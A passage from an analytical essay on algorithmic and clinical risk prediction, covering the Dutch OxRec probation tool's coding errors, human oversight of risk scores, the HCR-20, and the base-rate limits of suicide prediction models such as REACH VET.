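The inspectorate interviewed five officers about how they used the tool. Some said that OxRec counted as much in the final rating as their own estimate, that it left them with less to think through and justify, and that it could decide doubtful cases. Others said that they still had to justify their risk rating in full and could certainly depart from OxRec. Five officers can't represent the whole service, but their answers show that some officers experience the tool as more than advice.

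The best available evidence on how much the OxRec score influences the final rating comes from a study by Chantal van den Berg and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (2021), which the inspectorate summarises. They found that the score and the person's criminal history had the most influence. They concluded that OxRec was not decisive, though for violent reoffending it influenced the rating more than any other factor. Defenders of the service can fairly cite this study against the claim that software has replaced the officer. But the study also shows that the score substantially influences the rating, especially for the offences that matter most to public safety.

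### A formula that was wrong from the start

The score's influence on officers isn't necessarily bad. The probation service adopted OxRec because it worried that officers relied on gut feeling, and a score that never changed anyone's mind would be useless. The critics therefore need to show that officers follow the score even when they have good reason not to. OxRec's programming errors should have given officers such reasons for years.

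*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* lists three defects that had been in OxRec since the service began using it in 2018. The programmers had swapped the formulas for people who had and had not been in detention, so OxRec underestimated the risk for people who had been detained and overestimated it for those who had not. OxRec also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained, but the swap cancelled this mistake, so that group got the right formula. The weight for drug misuse in the general reoffending calculation was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made drug users' scores too low.

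The Dutch version also left out two items from the original Swedish tool, migration background and severe mental illness. The service removed migration background to avoid discriminating by ethnicity. The program gives everyone 30.75 per cent of the weight for a migrant, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. The Dutch records used to test the tool contained no data on severe mental illness, so the program calculates every score as if nobody had a condition such as psychosis. Since the original formula treats severe mental illness as raising the risk, people who have it receive a lower score than the developers intended.

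Officers had little chance of spotting this omission. OxRec includes a general item on psychological problems, so an officer who ticked it for a psychotic suspect could reasonably have assumed that the formula took the psychosis into account. The software doesn't show officers the weights, and the inspectorate found that the service didn't explain the tool well enough for officers to judge when it was less reliable.

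To estimate the effect, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, just over 2.9 million, and scored each one twice, first as the developers intended and then as the Dutch program did. For general reoffending, the program put 14.4 per cent of the combinations in too low a risk category and 6.7 per cent in too high a category. The shares were smaller for violent reoffending, at 4.2 and 1.7 per cent, because the two swapped formulas differ less there. The program underestimated the chance of general reoffending in 75 per cent of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. When it overestimated the chance, it did so by an average of 6.2 points.

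The well-known figure of 21 per cent is the sum of the two shares for general reoffending. In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the inspectorate rounded it up to "approximately a quarter" of recommendations. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system was wrong 20 per cent of the time. Both versions go further than the simulation can support. It gave every combination of answers the same weight, however rare it is among real suspects, so the share of real people in the wrong category could be higher or lower. It also counted a category as wrong if it differed from the result of the developers' formula, which itself has limited accuracy. Removing migration background counted as a deviation too, although the service had a good reason to remove it.

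A compulsory tool gave wrong percentages for about seven years without anyone in the service noticing. If officers had closely checked the scores against their own knowledge, one of them might have wondered why people with psychosis scored no higher than others. But an error of about five points is hard to see in a single case, and officers often never learn whether the people they assessed reoffended. The service's software tests and validation should have caught the errors, but the inspectorate found both inadequate.

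Officers departed from OxRec in 22 per cent of cases, and the program chose the wrong category in about 21 per cent of combinations. Officers may have corrected many of the errors without knowing the cause, but nobody has checked whether the cases in which they departed from OxRec were the ones it got wrong. Even if real cases resembled the simulation exactly, officers could have rejected all the wrong categories or accepted every one. The case therefore proves that the safeguards around the tool failed, but it does not show how often the officers' own judgement failed.

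### How a score can win without an order

The Dutch procedure suggests several ways in which authority may shift to the software while the rules stay the same. The inspectorate names *automation bias*, the tendency to overrate a system's output and accept it without enough checking. The podcast could well encourage this, because officers who believe they do no better than a coin toss have little reason to trust their doubts about the score. If they also don't know how the tool works, they can't tell which doubts are justified.

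The inspectorate also warns of *anchoring*, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Anchoring can affect even an officer who distrusts the tool. Suppose she is inclined to rate a man as medium risk and then sees "52 per cent, high". She may start looking for reasons why he could be high risk, although the evidence that led her to medium has not changed. If the software asked for her rating before showing the score, the score could still correct her, but her original view would be on record.

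The duty to justify a departure makes disagreeing with the software take more time than agreeing. Grove and Meehl would approve of that, since they want a high threshold for overriding a formula, but they assume that the formula works properly. When it doesn't, the same duty discourages officers from correcting it. The effort saved by relying on the software also encourages officers to agree with it, and some of the interviewed officers said that OxRec left them less to think about. Cynthia Liem, a professor at Delft University, told Dutch television that algorithms "make it very attractive not to think", according to DutchNews.nl.

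Software also affects which facts count. OxRec includes a neighbourhood score and the person's income, and the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued in 2020 that the neighbourhood score can stand in for ethnicity. The Dutch government told parliament that OxRec makes no direct distinction by race or ethnicity, but that the inspectorate thinks the neighbourhood score and income may both lead to indirect discrimination (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The probation service maintains that the neighbourhood score shifts the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. But an officer who considers the neighbourhood irrelevant can't see how much it changed the result in a particular case, so she can't correct for it.

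The influence may then grow when the report reaches the court. A judge reads OxRec's category and the officer's rating in the same document. If both are "high", they can look like two separate assessments that support each other, even if the officer chose "high" because of OxRec's category. The inspectorate did not study how judges read these reports.

Critics also fear that professionals lose the skill of judging risk when they no longer practise it, but this claim has the least evidence. The Dutch officers still interview people and fill in the whole questionnaire, and nobody has compared their unaided ratings with those of officers from before 2018. The worry is reasonable for professionals who rarely learn how their cases turned out, but that lack of feedback would be a problem even without software.

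### The suspension, and what nobody measured

The inspectorate told the probation service's directors about its first findings in July 2025, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, when the government sent the report to parliament. Officers now rely on the structured questionnaire and have a colleague check their ratings, according to the justice ministry's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The ministry calls OxRec a "mirror" for the officer's judgement and wants to bring it back once the service has made all the improvements, because it thinks the tool helps efficiency and consistency. The inspectorate regards OxRec as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, but the service disputes this.

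Members of parliament asked why the service had not stopped using OxRec sooner. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a written exchange dated 4 March, State Secretary Van Bruggen told the MP Struijs that a pause affected the daily work of many officers and that the service needed time to agree new working methods. Critics can take this as an admission of dependence, because officers who used OxRec only to check their own judgement at the end of the process should not have needed months to prepare to work without it. A more charitable explanation is that any large organisation needs time to change a compulsory form, however much the form influences decisions. The answer fits both explanations, so it adds only a little to the critics' case.

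Struijs also asked how many violent offenders had gone free early because of the errors. Van Bruggen answered that it was impossible to establish whether the errors had changed officers' advice, let alone courts' decisions. He argued that probation advice always rests on a human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. DutchNews.nl reported that Jessica Westerik, the probation service's director, could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the system, but thought it very unlikely. Neither she nor the critics have measurements to show how likely it was. The inspectorate did not examine the effect on advice or on prosecutors and judges.

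Van Bruggen is right about individual cases, but the service's records could show how much OxRec influenced officers on average. Suspects with a 49 and a 51 per cent chance of general reoffending are practically the same, but OxRec labels the first "medium" and the second "high". If officers' own ratings jumped at that point, the label must have influenced them. The correction of the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 allows another comparison, because it raised scores for people who had been in detention and lowered them for those who had not. If officers judged independently, their ratings of similar people should have stayed about the same. The government has promised parliament an update in autumn 2026 on the improvements, and including either comparison would make it much more informative.

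## The case for keeping the professional in charge

Defenders of the professional can accept most of the critics' account of OxRec and still reject their conclusion. The Dutch officers saw the score before they gave their own rating, had to justify disagreeing with it but not agreeing, and used a program that nobody had tested properly. The probation service could change all of that without giving up the tool. On this view, a score helps a professional as a blood test helps a doctor. The professional keeps her authority as long as the procedure requires her to form her own view, sets out when she should doubt the score and lets her act on that doubt.

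Some defenders would go further and have the professional assess risk from the start, without a formula. Structured professional judgement is the established method for this. One of its most widely used instruments is the HCR-20 (Historical-Clinical-Risk Management-20), a guide to assessing the risk of violence, now in its third version.

### Twenty factors and no formula

Secure psychiatric services in England routinely complete the HCR-20, according to *The Factor Structure and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist‐Short Version*. The evaluator works from the person's records and, where possible, an interview. Ten of the twenty factors are historical, such as earlier violence, substance use and traumatic experiences. Five are clinical and cover recent months, including insight, symptoms of major mental disorder and thoughts of violence. The other five concern the months ahead, such as living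 arrangements, support and coping with stress. *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* describes how the evaluator rates each factor twice, first as present, partly present or absent, and then for its relevance to the person.

An invented patient drinks heavily and has twice attacked his brother. Both times he was sober, had stopped taking his antipsychotic medication and believed his brother was poisoning him. His drinking and his illness are both present as risk factors, but the illness seems far more relevant to his violence. The evaluator next writes a *formulation*, a short explanation of why he has been violent and what might make him violent again. She then imagines scenarios. In one, he stops his medication while living with his brother and attacks him within weeks. In another, he moves to a hostel and begins to suspect a room-mate. For each,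 she considers who might be hurt, how badly and how soon, and what the warning signs would be.

The evaluator bases the management plan on the scenarios. It might include a home away from the brother, a monthly injection instead of daily tablets, and a nurse who knows to act if the patient talks about poison. The evaluator gives a final rating of low, moderate or high only after making this plan.

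The HCR-20 has no cut-offs. More risk factors generally mean more risk, but an evaluator can still give a high rating to a patient who has few of them but has named a victim and bought a knife. The evaluator can take such a fact into account without overriding anything, unlike in Meehl's broken-leg example, where the fact was an exception to the formula. Defenders also value the risk management plan more than the rating, because the plan identifies things that staff can change.

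Agencies sometimes reintroduce numerical scores. In the Australian state of Victoria, clinicians first score ten historical factors from a woman prisoner's file, and she gets the full assessment only if she scores at least 8 out of 20, according to *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women incarcerated*. Nobody writes a formulation for women who score lower. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study, describes efforts to match HCR-20 ratings to defined levels of violent reoffending. This would give courts a better idea of what "high" means, but they might also treat the rating as more exact than it is.

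### Is the final judgement as accurate as a formula?

Grove and Meehl would ask why the evaluator doesn't just add up her twenty ratings. *The Efficacy of Violence Prediction* (Yang, Wong and Coid, 2010) combined 28 studies that had each tested more than one instrument. All nine tools it compared, including the HCR-20 and several actuarial instruments, predicted violence moderately well, with about the same accuracy. But researchers often score the HCR-20 by adding up its items. When they do, equal accuracy shows that the list of factors is sound, but it is little evidence of whether the evaluator's final judgement improves on the total.

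The evidence on sexual offending is less favourable to professional judgement. *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2009) combined results from 118 samples. Actuarial instruments were the most accurate and unstructured opinion the least, with structured professional judgement in between. Accuracy fell when evaluators used their own judgement to adjust an actuarial score. This supports Grove and Meehl's advice to override scores rarely, at least for a tool such as Static-99R.

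Both reviews predate the third version of the HCR-20. *Risk factors for violence among female forensic inpatients with schizophrenia* cites a German study in which that version correlated with violent reoffending at 0.36 and with any reoffending at 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It also cites a median agreement between evaluators of 0.65, where 1 is perfect, so two careful people can still rate the same patient differently. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* gives an AUC between 0.69 and 0.77 for the Spanish-language second version. That is close to OxRec's range, but the populations differ too much to say which tool is better.

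A hospital that uses the HCR-20 instead of an actuarial instrument probably gives up little accuracy in predicting violence. The benefit depends on whether the risk management plans clinicians write with it prevent violence, which studies of predictive accuracy don't measure.

### Deciding first, and seeing less

Courts and probation services that want to keep using risk scores need protection against anchoring. The simplest is to make the professional record her own rating before the program shows its result. Managers can then see how often officers change their minds after seeing the score, and in which direction. The Dutch agreement figures could not show this. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, suggests a less demanding variant in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Assessors would decide several cases without the algorithm, and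 the organisation would compare the results.

Even Green (2021), a leading critic of human oversight, accepts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that prompting people for a preliminary decision can improve the way they use algorithmic advice. At least one of the experiments he cites used laypeople, so it is uncertain how probation officers would respond. An officer who knows the tool well might guess its category while writing down her rating, which would then not be fully independent. Another might stick to her first answer when the score is right, which supporters of formulas would count as a loss.

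Another safeguard is to show the prediction without a recommendation. A recommendation such as "detain" includes someone else's decision about how much risk to accept, and without it the judge has to make that decision herself. Albright's Kentucky results suggest that this matters, but a score on its own also has an effect. Green cites experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk assessment. A sentencing judge should also consider how serious the offence was, but she may focus on risk because it is the only consideration presented as a number.

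In its draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens favours displaying scores in neutral colours because a red score can imply guilt. It also suggests replacing some overall scores with descriptions such as "risk of theft" or "risk of burglary", which take more thought to interpret. These ideas are untested, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that changing the presentation could change the decision.

### Explaining the score to judges

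Regulators often hope that explanations will help professionals tell a sound score from a bad one. Yacoby, Green and colleagues tested this in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) with eight sitting judges in two American states, all from districts that use the PSA. They built realistic cases from Iowa court records, gave the judges the tool's recommendation for each one, and asked them to think aloud as they decided. Then they showed the judges a *counterfactual explanation*, a list of single changes to the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation. If one missed hearing more or less changes the recommendation a lot, a judge might reasonably trust it less.

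At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones and revised their decisions to fit. Some were baffled because one set of changes made the recommendation stricter and another made it more lenient, and they could not both be true. When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges generally ignored the list and left their decisions as they were, and one asked the question that became the paper's title. The last four judges had a longer live tutorial, and nearly all could explain the idea correctly, but they used it no more than the first four had.

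Yacoby and colleagues suspect that judges misread the hypotheticals because of their legal training. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but they are not used to asking how a formula would treat him if he had a different past. A judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction for a real one might jail somebody because of it.

The study was small. The judges completed an average of 4.4 cases each in interviews of about an hour, and they saw only one kind of explanation. Their comments suggest that simpler information might have been more useful. One judge could not see why a young man with no record scored 2 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest. The researchers attributed the score to his age, and a note that the PSA adds points for youth would have answered the judge's question. A list of OxRec's weights would have shown Dutch officers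 that psychosis added nothing to the score.

But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and one in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at detecting its errors. An agency would therefore have to test any explanation on the people who will use it, as this study did.

### Reasons for agreeing

If a Dutch officer had to give reasons for agreeing with the score as well as for departing from it, accepting the category would no longer save her work, and a reader could check whether she had considered anything besides the score. However, she might still paste in the same sentence every time.

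A duty to give reasons can also favour the software. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes an assessor who interviews a job applicant and doubts his ability to lead, then sees that an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 for leadership. A precise number is easier to defend on paper than an impression, even if the impression is right. The form would therefore have to accept observations from an interview as reasons.

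Green lists written justification of overrides, with a supervisor's approval, among the measures researchers still need to evaluate. Requiring reasons in both directions seems a sensible correction to the Dutch rule, but the evidence for it is no better. The extra work also varies between institutions. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) reports that judges in Harris County departed from release recommendations as much as 66 per cent of the time, and that a federal appeals court, in litigation over bail there, declined to require written reasons because the county would have had to produce 50,000 opinions a year. A probation officer who already writes a report on every case would have much less to add.

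### Checking the tool before anyone sees a score

All these measures rely on the professional to catch errors one case at a time, whereas software checks and local validation can catch many at once. A software check compares the program's results with those of the published formula for the same answers. Checking two invented suspects, identical except that one had spent a year in detention, would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas with a much smaller test than the Dutch inspectorate's simulation.

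Local validation compares a tool's predictions with what later happened to people where an agency uses it. It showed that OxRec overestimated risk in the Netherlands. The case for both checks is stronger than the case for anything shown to the officer, because the checks have already exposed errors that officers were poorly placed to see.

Predictions are harder to validate when staff act on them, because a successful intervention looks like a false alarm in the records. A program that keeps learning from those records would give less weight to the signs that prompted staff to step in, and could become less accurate because the hospital had prevented violence.

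Training could cover the tool's remaining weaknesses, such as groups on whom nobody has tested it, but often there is none. Garrett and Monahan found almost no training for judges on risk assessment in Virginia, even though admirers held up the state's sentencing tool as a national model. One judge reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and not going to psychics either. In 2016, only 42 per cent of the offenders whom the tool rated low risk received the alternative sentence they were eligible for. Scepticism may not be the main reason, since a strong majority of the judges said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison.

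Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore suggests changing the work as well as training people, for example by mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm has selected, so that assessors can't assume that every file contains a problem.

### What regulators and legislators ask for

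The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the guidance as practical help in four areas: people, technology and design, process, and governance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that some respondents to the draft asked what legal status it would have. The guidance creates no new duties, but it interprets a binding rule. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects if they rest "solely" on automated processing, and a parallel directive does the same for law enforcement. The restriction doesn't apply if a person intervenes meaningfully.

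According to the March draft, an assessor can intervene meaningfully only if they can consider facts the algorithm lacks, understand roughly how it reaches its result, and have enough time. If an algorithm treats an empty address field as suspicious, for example, an assessor can find out that the address is secret for the individual's protection. The assessor must also be able to overrule the algorithm in practice. The draft's example of someone who can't is a manager who sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct it. One of the eight judges in the PSA study was in a similar position. The tool's developer says that judges need not follow it, but this judge had been asked to do so while researchers evaluated it.

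The final guidance includes override rates among the things to monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). A rate close to zero would be a good reason to investigate. A higher rate does not prove good oversight, since professionals may be overriding the software in the wrong cases.

Some legislatures reserve decisions for clinicians. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapy with clients or detect clients' emotions or mental states. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. AI may draft treatment plans if the professional reviews and approves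 them, so the protection there depends on how carefully the professional reads each draft. The act applies only to therapy and does not cover risk scores in courts and probation. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a licensed clinician, not an algorithm, makes the decision.

### The objection that oversight excuses bad tools

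Green thinks laws of this kind can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" involvement. He argues that most research shows people can't provide the oversight that any of these policies rely on. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction.

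Green's second argument is that oversight rules make poor tools seem more respectable than they are. He argues that officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. Instead, the presence of a human reassures the public and gives the agency someone to blame when something goes wrong. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's errors. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so one that is never allowed to change a decision has no use.

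Dutch practice fits his second argument quite well. In advice from October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that government bodies may use automated risk scoring to select people for checks without specific legislation, provided that they have examined the risk of discrimination and that meaningful human intervention follows. Human intervention is therefore part of what makes the selection lawful. Yet the authority found that the Dutch tax administration did not always have this step, or could not show that it did.

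The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, has reported that simply adding a human to automated decision-making doesn't guarantee better outcomes or accountability, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The EDPS's later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) describes human oversight as one important control among the safeguards an organisation needs.

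Defenders of the professional can fairly reply to the first argument that much of Green's evidence concerns people who start from an algorithm's answer and decide whether to accept it. An HCR-20 evaluator assesses the patient herself, and an officer who records her own rating before seeing the tool's score does something similar. Neither has to be better at statistics than the tool, but each has to know something relevant that it leaves out. Green himself cites a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study also seem to have used information from outside the file. These are exceptions to a discouraging pattern, but they show that professionals can sometimes correct a tool's errors.

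In light of *Loomis*, defenders of keeping the professional in charge should concede that the score ought to change some decisions and that the procedure should show which ones, rather than claim that the score makes no difference. Recording the professional's rating before and after she sees the score would show which decisions changed.

The two sides are closer on the second argument than they seem. Green would let a government agency use an algorithm if it first published its reasons, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and won public approval. A defender who believes in the safeguards has little reason to refuse, but she may want to introduce them first and study the results later. OxRec makes that order hard to justify, because the probation service relied on its officers' judgement as a safeguard for seven years without measuring whether it worked. Before making the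 tool compulsory again, the service could have some officers give their rating before seeing the score and others after, then compare how well the two groups predict reoffending.

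## The case that prediction is too weak to decide about individuals

The most sceptical critics argue that neither software nor clinicians should detain, treat or discharge people according to a predicted risk category, because nobody can predict rare acts well enough for the category to mean much in an individual case. Supporters of formulas and defenders of professional judgement both assume that prediction will be good enough to use. If the critics are right, a better procedure or a better-tested program won't solve the problem. Their main argument is arithmetical, and it is strongest for suicide.

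### One death per hundred flags

In a hypothetical health service with 100,000 patients, 1 in 1,000, or 100 people, will die by suicide within a year. A model flags the patients it rates as high risk. It flags 50 per cent of the people who will die by suicide (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 95 per cent of everyone else unflagged (its *specificity*).

The model flags 50 of the 100 patients who will die. It also flags 5 per cent of the 99,900 who won't, which is another 4,995 patients. Of the 5,045 flagged patients, 50 die, so the positive predictive value is about 1 per cent. The other 50 deaths are among patients the model didn't flag.

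The flag is informative, since it raises a patient's chance of dying from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, but the chance is still small because it started so low. Statisticians measure the strength of a flag with the *positive likelihood ratio*, the number by which it multiplies the odds. This is the sensitivity divided by the share of patients who would not die but are flagged anyway, here 50 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 10. For half of the flagged patients to be people who would die, the ratio would have to be about 1,000, which at the same sensitivity requires a specificity of 99.95 per cent.

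The same model does far better when the event is common. If 20 per cent of the 100,000 people will do what the model predicts, it correctly flags 10,000 of them and wrongly flags 4,000 of the other 80,000. The positive predictive value is then about 71 per cent.

The objection from low base rates is therefore weaker for reoffending than for suicide. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, about 16 per cent of released defendants missed court or were rearrested, so critics of bail scores can't claim that nearly all the flags are false alarms. They have to argue instead that arrests are a poor measure of crime, or that even a minority of false alarms is too many when people lose their liberty. Violent crime is rarer, so predicting it is more like predicting suicide. Only about 2 per cent of those bail cases involved a new violent arrest, and at that base rate the same model would be correct for about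 17 per cent of the people it flagged.

The 71 per cent is also higher than most reoffending tools would achieve. A tool with OxRec's modest ability to rank people by risk would probably have a specificity nearer 80 per cent if it were set to catch half of the reoffenders. At a base rate of 20 per cent, its positive predictive value would then be about 38 per cent.

A psychiatrist with the same sensitivity and specificity as the model would raise the same number of false alarms. She may learn things in an interview that are not in the records, but she would need to be about a hundred times better than the model at distinguishing people who will die by suicide from those who will not for half of her warnings to be right.

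### What 53 studies found

The imaginary model is about as accurate as real ones. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis in PLOS Medicine, combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Across study types, sensitivity ranged from 45 to 82 per cent and specificity from 91 to 95 per cent. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients over time, the models missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide.

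The positive predictive value was 6 per cent for suicide and 16 to 17 per cent for self-harm. The figure for suicide is higher than the 1 per cent in the example because the base rate in these studies was higher, at 0.7 per cent a year. Spittal and colleagues also calculated what a model with a likelihood ratio of 10 would achieve in various populations:

| Predicted event | People to whom it happens within a year | Flagged people to whom it happens |
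|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 65.6% |

A clinician deciding whether to send someone home is usually worried about the next few days or weeks, so the last two rows, which cover a full year, are less usable than they look. Within four weeks of leaving a psychiatric hospital, 2.1 per cent of patients harm themselves. At that rate, even a model with twice the likelihood ratio would be right about only 30 per cent of the patients it flagged.

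Other reviews report better results. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* found a mean positive predictive value of 41 per cent across 46 articles and described the models' predictions as good on average. Study design probably explains much of the difference. Many researchers test a model on a sample they assembled, often half people who attempted suicide and half who did not. The base rate in such a sample is 50 per cent, so most of the people the model flags did attempt suicide. Spittal and colleagues corrected for this by applying base rates from ordinary patient populations. The review of 46 articles also covered suicidal thoughts, which are much more common than suicide.

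Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than the old paper scales, and too inaccurate for screening patients or choosing who gets intensive treatment. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, which makes any precise figure less reliable. But the flaw they stress most, testing on artificial samples, makes models look more accurate than they are, so better research may not produce better results.

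### England tells clinicians to stop

This view is now official guidance on suicide in England. In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service, advised clinicians treating people who self-harm not to use risk tools to predict suicide or further self-harm. It also advised against using the tools to decide whom to treat or discharge. NICE gave the same advice about overall ratings of low, medium or high risk, so the guidance also covers ratings that clinicians make without a tool.

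NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) extended the approach to all mental health practitioners in the country, including those in private and voluntary services. It calls sorting patients into fixed risk categories "unacceptable", because suicidal impulses can change within minutes. It also reports that about five of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day are in contact with mental health services, and that staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact.

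A risk rating can be informative even when most deaths occur among patients rated low risk, so NHS England goes too far in taking this figure as proof that risk ratings don't work. If clinicians rate 95 per cent of patients as low risk, and 80 per cent of the deaths occur in that group, the remaining 5 per cent of patients are nearly five times as likely to die as the others. The figure better supports the narrower point that a low rating is no reason to refuse someone help.

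An official's *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) makes a similar mistake. It reports that suicide risk tools have a positive predictive value below 5 per cent and concludes that they are wrong more than 95 per cent of the time, but that error rate applies only to the people they flag. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because the imaginary model classifies about 95 per cent of all patients correctly, while a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9 per cent of them.

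Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included very little evidence, yet the guideline drew firm conclusions from it. The later meta-analysis provides much of the missing evidence on machine learning, and its findings are consistent with NICE's advice. It doesn't show that every future tool will fail, although a flat prohibition can imply this.

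### What replaces the risk category

NHS England wants clinicians to ask what would make a patient safer, whatever their predicted risk. The clinician first talks with the patient about suicidal thoughts, past attempts and what has kept them alive, without working through a checklist. Together they write a short formulation, much as in an HCR-20 assessment. In the guidance's example, Jamil attempted suicide after his business failed and has not ruled out trying again. Alcohol, migraines and feeling like a burden make him more likely to act on the impulse, while exercise, his brother and hopes for a new business make him less likely to.

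The formulation leads to a safety plan, which lists Jamil's warning signs, things he can do by himself, people and places that could distract him, friends or relatives he can ask for help, and professional contacts. The last step is to make his surroundings safer, for example by having someone else look after his medicines. The plan would be useful whether his chance of dying this year was 1 per cent or 10 per cent, so the clinician doesn't need to know which. Spittal and colleagues add that several treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy and brief follow-up contacts, reduce repeated self-harm, and that hospitals can offer them without ranking patients first.

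The guidance still leaves room for prediction. It accepts that clinicians must sometimes call the emergency services, break confidentiality or admit a patient to hospital, and it encourages them to tell colleagues how worried they are, as in "I'm very concerned about their safety today". A clinician who admits somebody because of such a concern is forecasting what might happen at home over the next hours or days, based on what the patient says and does now. That may be more accurate than a forecast covering a year and based on records, but the guidance gives no figures to show it. A thorough sceptic would also have to ask whether emergency detention passes the test applied to the tools.

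The guidance also tells practitioners to use different principles for other dangers, such as harm to others. A hospital in England can therefore follow it and still complete an HCR-20 for a patient who might be violent.

### Why a weak prediction may still be worth acting on

People who want to keep suicide models can accept all of the arithmetic and still reply that the positive predictive value a model needs depends on what happens to the people it flags. Suppose a hospital flags 100 patients, one of whom would otherwise die by suicide. Detaining all of them for a month would take away 3,000 days of liberty, nearly all from people who would have lived anyway, and detention can itself do harm. Telephoning all of them would take a few days of staff time. If the calls prevented even one in ten of these deaths, the hospital would make 1,000 calls for each life saved, and many people would think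 that well worth doing.

The calls can also help the other 99. Many flagged patients have had a recent overdose, severe depression or repeated emergency visits, so they may need help even if they would never have died by suicide.

Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation that supports this reply. At a specificity of 95 per cent, follow-up contacts could be cost-effective if the model caught at least 17 per cent of cases, and cognitive behavioural therapy if it caught at least 36 per cent. They estimate that real models catch about 45 per cent, but object that most of the people who will die still fall below the cut-off and miss out on treatment. This objection is strong if a hospital could treat everyone, or if staff take the absence of a flag as permission to send someone home. It is weaker where therapists are scarce, because most of the people below the cut-off would then go without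 therapy under any system. The hospital would still have to choose whom to treat, even if it chose by need, as NICE recommends.

### REACH VET, a programme built on offers

The best real test of the reply is REACH VET, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run in all its health facilities since 2017. Each month, software scans the records of everyone who has received VA care in the past two years, ranks these patients by their estimated risk of suicide, and flags the top 0.1 per cent at each facility. The number of flags therefore depends on how many patients there are, not on how high their risk is that month. According to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, the model estimates risk over the next 30 days and flagged about 6,800 patients a month in 2021.

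The first design used 381 facts from the records. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) reports that Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor, helped cut them to 61 with a form of regression that drops items adding little to the prediction. The 61 included recent suicide attempts, certain medicines, emergency visits and diagnoses such as depression.

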